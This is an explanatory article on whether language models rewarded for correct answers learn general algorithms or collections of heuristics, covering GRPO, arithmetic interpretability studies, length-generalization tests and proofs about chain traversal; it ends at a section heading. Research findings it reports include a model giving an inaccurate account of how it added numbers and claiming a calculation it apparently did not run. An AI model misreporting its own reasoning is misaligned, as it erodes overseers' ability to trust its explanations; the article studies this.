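# Do models rewarded for right answers learn general algorithms or collections of heuristics?

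## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many then add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program scores the attempts. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The base model is the model before this second stage.

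An outcome reward depends only on whether the model's answer is right. A model that answers nearly all its training problems correctly may therefore have learned either one procedure that works on every problem of that kind or many narrow rules that together cover the training problems. The difference hardly matters on problems like those in training, but it matters a good deal when problems are longer or arranged in an unfamiliar way.

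### How a reward for answers trains a model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines the outcome reward as 1 when a checking program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward instead scores the intermediate steps. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect, and a model can exploit a badly specified one. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, coding and games.

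*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known case, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a prescribed format, but did not constrain its reasoning before the answer. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training method was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model produces a group of answers and the checking program scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage, a number for how far it did better or worse than its group:

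advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a group of four answers receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the correct answer's tokens more probable in that context and the other three answers' tokens less probable. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer in its group. The only correct answer in a group of sixteen, the group size for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would get about +3.87.

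Under outcome supervision, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a solution that reaches the right answer as much as it reinforces the decisive step. *AudioRSI* (2026), which studies models that reason about sound, points out that a lucky guess therefore receives the same reward as careful analysis.

That is true of a single answer, and less true over a long run of training. Guesses succeed only sometimes, so a method that succeeds more often collects more positive advantages. The reward does rank methods, then, but by one thing only, their success rate on the training problems. And the ranking stops at the top. If every answer in a group is correct, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero, so the group teaches nothing, as *F-GRPO* (2026) points out. (The same happens when every answer is wrong.)

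### Two ways to add

Adding two-digit numbers illustrates the question. The schoolbook method adds each column from the right, writes down the last digit of the sum and carries the rest. It uses a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, which work for numbers of any length.

A different solution divides the numbers from 10 to 99 into eighteen bands of five (10–14, 15–19 and so on) and stores the range in which the sum must fall for each pair of bands. A number in 35–39 plus a number in 55–59, for example, gives a sum from 90 to 98. The solution also stores the last digit that each pair of last digits produces. For 36 + 59, the range rule leaves nine candidates, the last-digit rule gives 5, and only 95 fits both. Since a range never spans more than nine consecutive numbers, the two rules together always leave exactly one answer. With 324 range rules and 100 last-digit rules, this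 solution gets all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers right. It has no answer for 336 + 459. Sums of two three-digit numbers would need another 32,400 range rules, each learned separately.

Carrying is a general algorithm, meaning one procedure that is used on every instance and stays correct on instances that are larger than those in training or arranged differently. Each range rule is a heuristic, which gives good answers on some range of inputs but has no guarantee outside it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "bag of heuristics" for many such rules acting together with no single procedure behind them. The paper describes language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text prediction, so its finding is not by itself evidence about reinforcement learning.

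If training contains only two-digit sums, both solutions earn full reward on every problem. Once a model has settled on the range rules, training no longer pushes it towards carrying, because every answer in each group is correct and the advantages are zero. Anything that favours carrying must come from what the base model already does, which solution training reaches first, or a wider choice of problems.

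Estimating can be part of a general algorithm, just as carrying can. A model that could estimate any sum to within a few units, at any length, and then get the last digit right would have a general algorithm, though an unusual one. The range rules are not a general algorithm because a person or a training process has to supply each range individually.

Formal work confirms that a model can earn near-perfect reward by more than one method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model must find the end of a chain of linked points. One solution follows the chain directly to the end, while another wanders, mostly backwards, until it happens to reach it. Both can earn a reward arbitrarily close to 1. They differ more in efficiency than in generality, since the second also reaches the end from any starting point.

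The training data may not determine which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. With the training set fixed, small changes in the settings and starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies that these solutions are versions of a single algorithm if described abstractly enough. Both claims can be true, because the number of algorithms depends partly on how much detail one uses to distinguish them. For predicting behaviour, the useful level of detail is the one at which two solutions start to give different answers.

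### In the weights or in the text

Reasoning models usually write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. A procedure can therefore run inside the network as it produces a single token, or across the text, with each written line serving as input to the next.

A model can follow a general algorithm in its written reasoning while its weights contain something close to a lookup table. For example, a model that writes out long addition needs only a single-digit sum at each column, which its weights could supply from a stored table. The loop over columns takes place in the text. To ask whether such a model adds by a general algorithm, one must therefore specify whether it may write out its steps.

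What a model writes also may not reflect what it computes. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this happens because models learn to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but have to develop their own internal methods for doing it.

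That explanation came after the answer. Text written before the answer can help produce it, but does not always. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that the network represented the intermediate step described in the chain of thought, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. A written procedure counts as the model's procedure only to the extent that the answer depends on it, which can be tested by changing a line and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

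### Slips, and degrees of generality

A person can know a correct algorithm, such as long division, and still get some answers wrong. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, concluding that neither passing nor failing a single test shows whether a system has a capacity.

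Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently and with no chance to correct itself, it gets t steps right with probability p^t. The chance of completing every step correctly falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone by removing the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were near perfect on the first step, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

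The error rate also rose once a model's own mistakes were in the conversation. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and they carried out far more steps, with GPT-5 completing more than 2,100 in one turn. So a score that collapses as problems grow, even faster than p^t, is compatible with a model that has the right procedure but executes it unreliably.

This defence can excuse too much unless someone checks it case by case, testing the choice of steps separately from their execution. *LEAD* (2026) did this for Openai's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that involves swapping two sets of pieces along a row, and found that the model had more trouble carrying out moves than choosing them. The opposite pattern also occurs. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), GPT-5.5 received a sketch of the solution to each of 57 mathematical problems and completed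 162 of 171 attempts within its first block of reasoning. Since it rarely failed with a sketch, its failures without one must come mostly from not finding the approach. When a model writes out its work, one can also sort the errors directly. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) separates the choice of a method that cannot give the right answer, or that relies on intuition without a guarantee, from slips such as skipping a node or updating a value incorrectly.

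"General" also comes in degrees, since a model can have a good algorithm for one family of problems and still not generalize beyond it. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, distinguish three kinds of generalization. A model may extend a method to harder instances, such as from counting rectangles in an octagon to counting them in a twelve-sided figure. It may combine methods it learned separately, such as factorizing polynomials and finding greatest common divisors, to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Or it may replace a familiar method with a better one, as when listing cases becomes impractical and it is easier to overcount and subtract. When they fine-tuned Qwen models on such problems, the first kind of generalization improved notably, the second only a little, and the third hardly at all. Those models were far weaker than today's, and the ordering may hold up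 better than the sizes of the gains.

### Four kinds of test

The most direct test is to train a model on small problems and test it on larger ones. Rules tied to the training range should fail on the larger problems, as the range rules for addition do above 99. Success beyond the training range (length generalization) rules out a collection of such rules, but not a heuristic that happens to scale. For example, a model that adds each column but never carries is right on numbers of any length as long as no column sums to more than 9, so it could pass a poorly chosen test set of long sums. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the procedure, or it may have made one error in a thousand steps or run out of room to write.

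A second test keeps the size fixed and changes the arrangement. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, argue that evaluations often fail to separate these two kinds of change. They define compositional generalization as success on new combinations of known steps at sizes within the training range. Their task is Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. They removed one solution pattern, A/B + C, from training, along with every larger pattern built on it, and then tested whether the model could produce these patterns. A model that passes is not relying on whole-solution templates from its reinforcement learning, but it may have seen the pattern in pretraining, so the base model needs the same test. If the model fails, it may lack a way of combining steps, or it may have the steps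 but find this particular combination hard to plan.

Both tests look only at answers, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that several distinct explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well. The third kind of test therefore looks inside the network. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information, such as the position of a piece on a board, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this supports only limited conclusions, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) specifies that it is not evidence that the model uses the information.

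Causal interventions, in which researchers change an internal activation and observe whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts, provide some of that evidence. Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Probes and interventions can disagree. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places where a probe could read the count but changing the activations had no effect, and others where changing them altered the answer even though a probe could read little of the count.

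Interventions have limits too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to say whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two different algorithms for the task passed the causal test perfectly, each at several locations in the network. The researchers could search this network exhaustively, which isn't possible with a language model. A successful intervention is good evidence that a particular intermediate result matters on the inputs tested. It is weaker evidence that no other algorithm fits, and it leaves open what happens on larger inputs. Failure to find an algorithm shows even less, since Anthropic reports that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

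The last kind of test uses problems made deliberately unfamiliar, or adversarial problems, which someone has found by searching for ones the model gets wrong. A single adversarial failure, if it repeats and is not a slip, shows that the procedure is not correct everywhere, but it is very little evidence of how much of the ordinary range the procedure covers. If the search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. One problem with unfamiliar tests is that nobody outside the developer may know what was in the training data, so a model can pass because a problem resembles something it was trained on. A model can also fail because of the test's format. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials where models get neither.

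### Whether the skill is new

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacked or only makes existing ones more reliable. This is a separate question from whether the model uses general algorithms or heuristics. For example, a base model may already be able to write out long addition but do so only one time in ten. If training raises this to every time, it has added no new method, even though the method is fully general. Training may also produce a trick that the base model never used but that works on only one family of puzzles.

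The usual measure in that dispute is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and compute the chance that a random k of the n include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over problems

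Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 32 samples is correct, pass@1 is about 3% and pass@16 is 50%. As k rises, pass@k shifts from measuring how reliably the model succeeds to measuring whether it can succeed at all. Park and colleagues add a stricter measure, the share of problems on which all 32 samples are correct. Getting all 32 right is closer to what one would expect of a model that has an algorithm and executes it well.

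Neither figure shows which method a model used. Blind guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@16 of about 99%. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also criticize pass@k for not showing which strategies a model is using. They chose a task in which a program can check every written step as well as the answer, so it can detect when a model reaches a right answer through an invalid shortcut.

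## Arithmetic: narrow rules in the weights, written procedures in the text

Arithmetic is a convenient first case because most people know a general algorithm for it and problems can be any length. The evidence for a bag of heuristics comes mainly from Nikankin and colleagues, who examined the internals of four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. These models were not rewarded for right answers, so the findings describe a starting point for reinforcement learning rather than its result.

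### How a language model works out 226 − 68

The model receives four tokens (226, −, 68 and =) and has to give 158 as the next one. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so the model must compute the whole answer inside the network, without writing out intermediate steps.

To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its internal activations. They then ran it on 226 − 68, swapping in the saved activation of one component at a time. A component mattered if the swap made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The feed-forward layers there, which process one position at a time, did most of the remaining computation.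 Together, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything else with average activations.

In each of the later feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per operation (1.5% of the layer) were enough. The researchers mapped which pairs of numbers made each neuron fire and which answers it promoted, then compared the maps with a list of simple patterns. Some neurons respond when the result falls in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder, such as when the first number is even, or to a digit pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place. Some respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction these promote the answer 0. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one pattern. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list was long, the researchers drew it up after looking at the neurons, and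 they counted an overlap of 60% as a match.

One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, this leaves 31 candidates. Suppose a second neuron promotes results from 130 to 160 and a third promotes results that end in 8. The layer-24 neuron is real, and the other two illustrate types in the catalogue. Only 158 gets a boost from all three, and every other number gets at most two. In this example, each neuron only has to fire on the right set of number pairs, without computing the exact difference, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total score.

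If that is how the model subtracts, removing one kind of rule should lower accuracy without eliminating it, since the other rules still favour the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. For each problem, they also silenced neurons whose rules applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while silencing as many randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. This is much better evidence than the 91%, because it shows that the labels predict which problems the model will get wrong when neurons are silenced.

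Using these rules, Llama3-8B scored 97% on addition, 96% on subtraction and 84% on multiplication, with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. In versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training, the final set of rules built up gradually, with no sign of a competing mechanism at any stage.

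### A bag of rules or an unfamiliar algorithm

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) gives a tidier and more detailed account of the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combines a final 6 with a final 9 to get the last digit, 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate picks out 95 as long as it is off by less than 5.

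The 6-plus-9 component was also active in text that looks nothing like a sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year followed from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should. Although a single memorized sum is narrow, the model reuses this one much as the schoolbook method reuses its table of single-digit sums.

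Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, go further and argue that there is one algorithm. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, along with Llama3.1-8B. According to their account, these models represent a number *a* as a point on a generalized helix, with one coordinate for its size and two for each of four circles:

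a → a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each circle works like a clock dial that repeats every T numbers. To add 36 and 59 on the dial of ten, where each unit is 36 degrees, 36 sits at 216 degrees (the same place as 6) and 59 at 324 degrees (the same place as 9). The angles add to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which points to 5. On the dial of a hundred, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add to 342 degrees, which points to 95.

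To test this, the researchers replaced the model's internal state for a number with its nine-coordinate description and measured how far this restored the correct answer's score. On addition in GPT-J, the helical description restored 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the complete original state and 3.09 for a polynomial description. They traced the sum's helix to layers 14 to 18 and found that later layers use it to produce the answer. They could not isolate the operation that turns two helices into one. They suspect it uses a trigonometric identity, but say the method may be one of several that the models combine.

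The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to the sum's position on the dial of a hundred would fire for a range of results, and one that responds to the dial of ten would fire for a last digit. Both would count as heuristics in the catalogue of Nikankin and colleagues. The catalogue also includes neurons for results divisible by 8, which do not follow so directly from these dials, and Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. The accounts differ on what makes these neurons fire. The network has an algorithm if it computes the sum once and many neurons respond to the result, but a bag of heuristics if each neuron has separately learned which pairs of numbers to fire on. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that would settle this question.

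But neither mechanism is a general algorithm for addition. The helix experiments covered only sums of numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right, and GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100. Claude's two paths have a similar limit, because combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, however long the numbers are. A ten-digit sum would require an estimate accurate to about one part in two billion. To add long numbers, a model needs some way of working through the columns.

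### Longer numbers without written steps

Evidence suggests that models do work column by column. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes earlier work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. It also describes Wen and colleagues' explanation of addition errors, in which the network holds the carry as a noisy quantity and rounds it down. The units in 46 + 53 add up to 9, which gives 0.9 and no carry, while those in 47 + 53 add up to 10, which gives 1.0 and a carry of 1. A little noise is enough to flip either result, but a column that adds up to 4 or 15 is fairly safe.

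Errors of this kind also appear in much stronger models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. The prompt asked for just the answer, which does not by itself stop a reasoning model from working in hidden text first. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It failed mainly when it did not use code or miscopied the result.

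Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One was the close-carry error, in which a column adds up to 9 or 10 and the model carries when it should not, or fails to carry when it should. A model writes its answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so it has to anticipate them. Close-carry errors behaved as if they occurred independently, each with a fixed probability. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, or roughly 19 columns in a sum of 100-digit numbers. A model that got each of these wrong 5% of the time would get all 19 right only about 38% of the time.

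This is what column addition with an unreliable carry would produce. Rules based on the range a whole number falls in would fail differently, and no training set could supply them for 100-digit numbers. But in the other common mistake, the model misaligned the numbers before adding them. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted one by three digits, and Bie and colleagues link such errors to how models divide long numbers into tokens. Accuracy also sometimes rose with length, which a constant rate of slips would not produce. The models seem to have a fairly general way of adding a column and a more fragile way of finding which digits belong in it. Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble mainly with carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble mainly with alignment.

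Multiplication is harder than addition because the carries are larger. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but in 99 × 99 the tens column carries 17. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but frontier models can't solve five-digit ones this way.

Small models' mistakes suggest why answers can be close and still wrong. Bolton and colleagues gave five of them 16,991 multiplications to answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. This would make sense if the network tracked odd and even separately from the exact digit, as on the helix's dial of two. The effect isn't general to language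 models, though, because Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B didn't show it.

A network can do better than this without writing out steps, but training on answers alone may not be enough. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models with two to twelve layers that all stayed below 1% accuracy on four-digit multiplication after standard fine-tuning, stuck on a solution that further training could not improve. Another model started training with written intermediate steps, which were gradually removed. As the UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* explains, that model computed products of pairs of digits in its early layers, stored them at particular positions and retrieved the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. So the weights can handle much of the bookkeeping of long multiplication, though in these experiments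 models learned to do this only when training included intermediate steps.

### What writing adds, and what reward adds

Letting a model write out its steps makes a large difference to its arithmetic, even when its weights stay the same. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested several models at different reasoning settings and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

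| Model | Addition, least reasoning | Addition, most reasoning | Multiplication, least reasoning | Multiplication, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |

GPT-5 has the lowest multiplication score of the three with minimal reasoning and by far the highest with maximal reasoning. Its advantage evidently comes from the reasoning it writes out rather than from better multiplication knowledge stored in its weights.

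In an early round of an informal test, *Are LLMs any good at mental math* reported average accuracy across many models of 96% on a two-digit multiplication, 66% on a four-digit one, 24% on a six-digit one and 0% on a nine-digit one. OpenAI's reasoning models failed only the nine-digit problem. One of them, o3-mini-high, handled 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 by splitting the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234, a step that works at any length. By June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 gave the right product in all five attempts at each of seven problems. However, the test has only one problem per size, and the largest is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, whose digits run in order, so its product may well be in the training text.

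None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning, since a base model can write out steps too. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show how a reward for answers can favour writing out steps. Their main task was parity, which amounts to finding whether one of two values appears an odd or even number of times in a list of 50 items. In one set of experiments, a quarter of the training texts worked through the list item by item and the rest gave only the answer. After training on text prediction, the model wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got the answer right when it did. The rest of the time it guessed, and was right half the time.

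Suppose the model now trains only on its own correct answers. Out of 1,000 attempts, 250 are worked solutions, all correct, and 750 are guesses, of which 375 are correct. Worked solutions were 25% of the attempts but make up 40% of the next round's training data. Each round doubles the odds of a worked solution, from 1:3 to 2:3, 4:3 and then 8:3, so after three rounds the model writes out its steps 73% of the time. In the experiments, reinforcement learning took the model's most likely answer from chance to 100% correct after a handful of training sequences, and the answer's length rose from 1 token to 50. With text prediction alone, the model was still guessing after about ten million examples. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same effect in small models trained from scratch to multiply.

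A quarter of the examples already contained the procedure, and the reward made it more common because it succeeded more often than guessing. By the same reasoning, if a model's written working were less reliable than its direct answers, the reward would tend to make written working less common.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, ran the most direct test of whether the procedure extends to longer numbers. They used GRPO to train two Qwen models on multiplication, with a reward of 1 for the right product and 0 for anything else. In one set of experiments, each run used training problems of a single length, and the researchers tested the model on other lengths. Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-, five- or six-digit problems alone, and in each case the skill generalized to numbers of up to nine digits. Accuracy dropped sharply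 beyond that.

Going from six digits to nine raises the number of single-digit products from 36 to 81. A written procedure that repeats the same steps could have produced this result, but rules tied to six-digit problems could not. The sharp drop is harder to interpret. Accumulated small errors would cause a more gradual decline, from 44% at nine digits to 37% at ten if the model got each product right 99% of the time. The model may lose track of which digits to combine, or it may reach the 8,192-token limit on its answers, and accuracy by length can't distinguish between these explanations. The base model had also very probably seen long multiplication written out in pretraining, so reward may have made that method more frequent and reliable without teaching a new one.

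A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, passed 90% within 100 training steps on three- or four-digit problems. On five-digit problems alone it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. With no correct answers to reinforce, outcome reward has almost nothing to work with. Huang and colleagues derive a formula for this in a simplified setting, where the training signal from a problem with L steps is proportional to

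Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

Δ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct next step to an irrelevant one. With 20 steps, a Δ of 0.9 gives a signal about 25,000 times as strong as a Δ of 0.5. Practice on shorter problems can supply the missing signal for longer ones by raising their Δ too. When the 4B model trained on a mixture of four-, six- and ten-digit problems, the lengths became learnable in order, and the model made some progress even on ten digits. With a mixture of four, ten and eighteen digits, progress beyond four digits stalled for a long time, and accuracy on eighteen digits stayed at zero.

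## Following a chain through a graph: a proof of when the general procedure is learned

The 4B model that Huang and colleagues trained made some progress on ten-digit multiplication when its training also included shorter problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues chose a task simple enough that they could prove why short problems help and which of several workable procedures a network learns from them.

### The task and two ways to solve it

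The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point. For example, the links might be 7→2, 5→8, 2→4, 1→5, 4→3 and 8→6, and the starting point 2. These links form the chains 7→2→4→3 and 1→5→8→6, so the right answer is 3. The model writes one point, or vertex, at a time and stops as soon as it writes the last vertex of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that vertex is the end of the chain it started on and 0 otherwise, so guessing between the two ends is right half the time.

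Direct traversal means finding the link that begins at the current vertex and writing the vertex it leads to. In the example, this gives 4 and then 3. The same rule applies at every vertex, however far away the end is, so it is a general algorithm.

A network can also earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth along its chain. From each vertex it usually steps back, sometimes steps forward and almost never leaves the chain. At the first vertex it can only go forward, so it eventually reaches the end. On a chain of ten vertices, a walk that steps back 60% of the time takes an average of about 404 steps to get from the first vertex to the last, compared with nine for direct traversal.

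### Why the network has to write

A network could avoid both methods by outputting the right end immediately. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this perfectly for chains of every length, assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits.

Each layer of a transformer does a lot of work in parallel, but the number of layers does not grow with the problem. Without written steps, such a network can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists call this class TC⁰. Another class, NC¹, allows circuits to get slowly deeper as the input grows. One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is to work out the combined effect of a long sequence of shuffles of five objects. The researchers show how to rewrite this shuffling problem as a chain problem.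 A fixed-depth network that always identified the correct end of a chain could therefore solve the shuffling problem too. TC⁰ would then contain all of NC¹, which few theorists believe.

The theorem rules out a perfect one-step solution, but it doesn't rule out a collection of heuristics that is almost always right. It shows that for some chain lengths a one-step network must get at least one problem wrong, and the guaranteed shortfall from full reward is only 1/((2n)! × 2(n − 1)), where n is the number of vertices in each chain. With n = 10 that would be about one part in 4 × 10¹⁹. The same argument covers any fixed number of written steps, so a perfect solution has to write more steps as the chains get longer.

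Parity, the main task in Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments, differs from following a chain because a shallow transformer can represent the parity of a list of any length. Their networks failed to answer without writing out the steps because learning to do so takes an unreasonable number of examples. The steps make parity easier to learn, but for long chains a network can't get every answer right without them.

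### What short examples contribute

The proof about learning assumes that the network starts with a little competence. At its first step, the network is more likely to go forward than back by a fixed margin, and its chance of switching to the other chain is at least some fixed value. The forward preference represents what pretraining provides. The chance of switching ensures that the network does not start close to either of the two solutions.

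A simplified example shows why the length of the examples matters. Suppose that each step has a 0.2 chance of a jump, that the network always finishes correctly if it never jumps, and that it has a 0.5 chance of success if it does. When the end is three steps away, it avoids jumping with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so it succeeds with probability 0.512 + 0.488/2, or about 0.76. When the end is 20 steps away, it almost always jumps at some point, and its chance of success is about 0.506.

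Now suppose that a small change in the weights lowers the chance of a jump from 0.20 to 0.19. Success rises by about one percentage point on three-step examples, by 0.16 points on 20-step examples, and by less than one part in a billion on 100-step examples. Training adjusts the weights according to differences like these, so long examples provide almost no signal, even though the network gets half of them right. This failure differs from the one in five-digit multiplication, where the small Qwen model had no correct answers to reinforce. Here the network has plenty of correct answers, but it reached nearly all of them by luck.

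Short examples do provide a signal, and the weights they improve also control the steps on long examples. Once the chance of a jump falls to 0.01, the network succeeds on 100-step examples about 68% of the time, and these examples begin to provide a signal too.

The actual proof has the same structure. It defines a long jump as any move that changes the distance to the end by two or more. After such a jump the network is equally likely to finish on either chain, which gives

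success = (1 − h) × (success without a long jump) + h/2

where h is the probability of at least one long jump.

The positive theorem assumes that a share c of the training examples start within s steps of the end, where s stays constant as the chain length n grows. After a training time of order n²c⁻¹ε⁻², every step the network takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This bound quadruples if the chain length doubles or the tolerated error ε halves, and doubles if the share of short examples halves. The theorem also requires any remaining examples to start farther from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain. With chains of 100 vertices, for example, training could use distances of 1 to 3 and 51 to 99, but not 4 to 50. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this gap is an artefact of their proof, and their experiments succeed without it.

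The guarantee holds for any test distribution over starting points on pairs of n-vertex chains, so the network can handle many more steps than any training example required. It does not cover chains with more vertices than those in training. It also weakens over a long route, because it applies to single steps. With ε at 0.01, the chance that 20 steps in a row all go forward could be as low as 82%. To keep whole routes reliable as chains grow, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/n, which raises the bound to the order of n⁴, still far below exponential.

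The negative theorem shows that without short examples, learning takes at least exponential time in the number of vertices n. If every training example starts more than some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the probability of any output stays within ε of its initial value until time ε²e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant that does not depend on n. If κ were 0.1, doubling the chain from 100 to 200 vertices would make this time about 22,000 times as long.

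### Small networks, then language models

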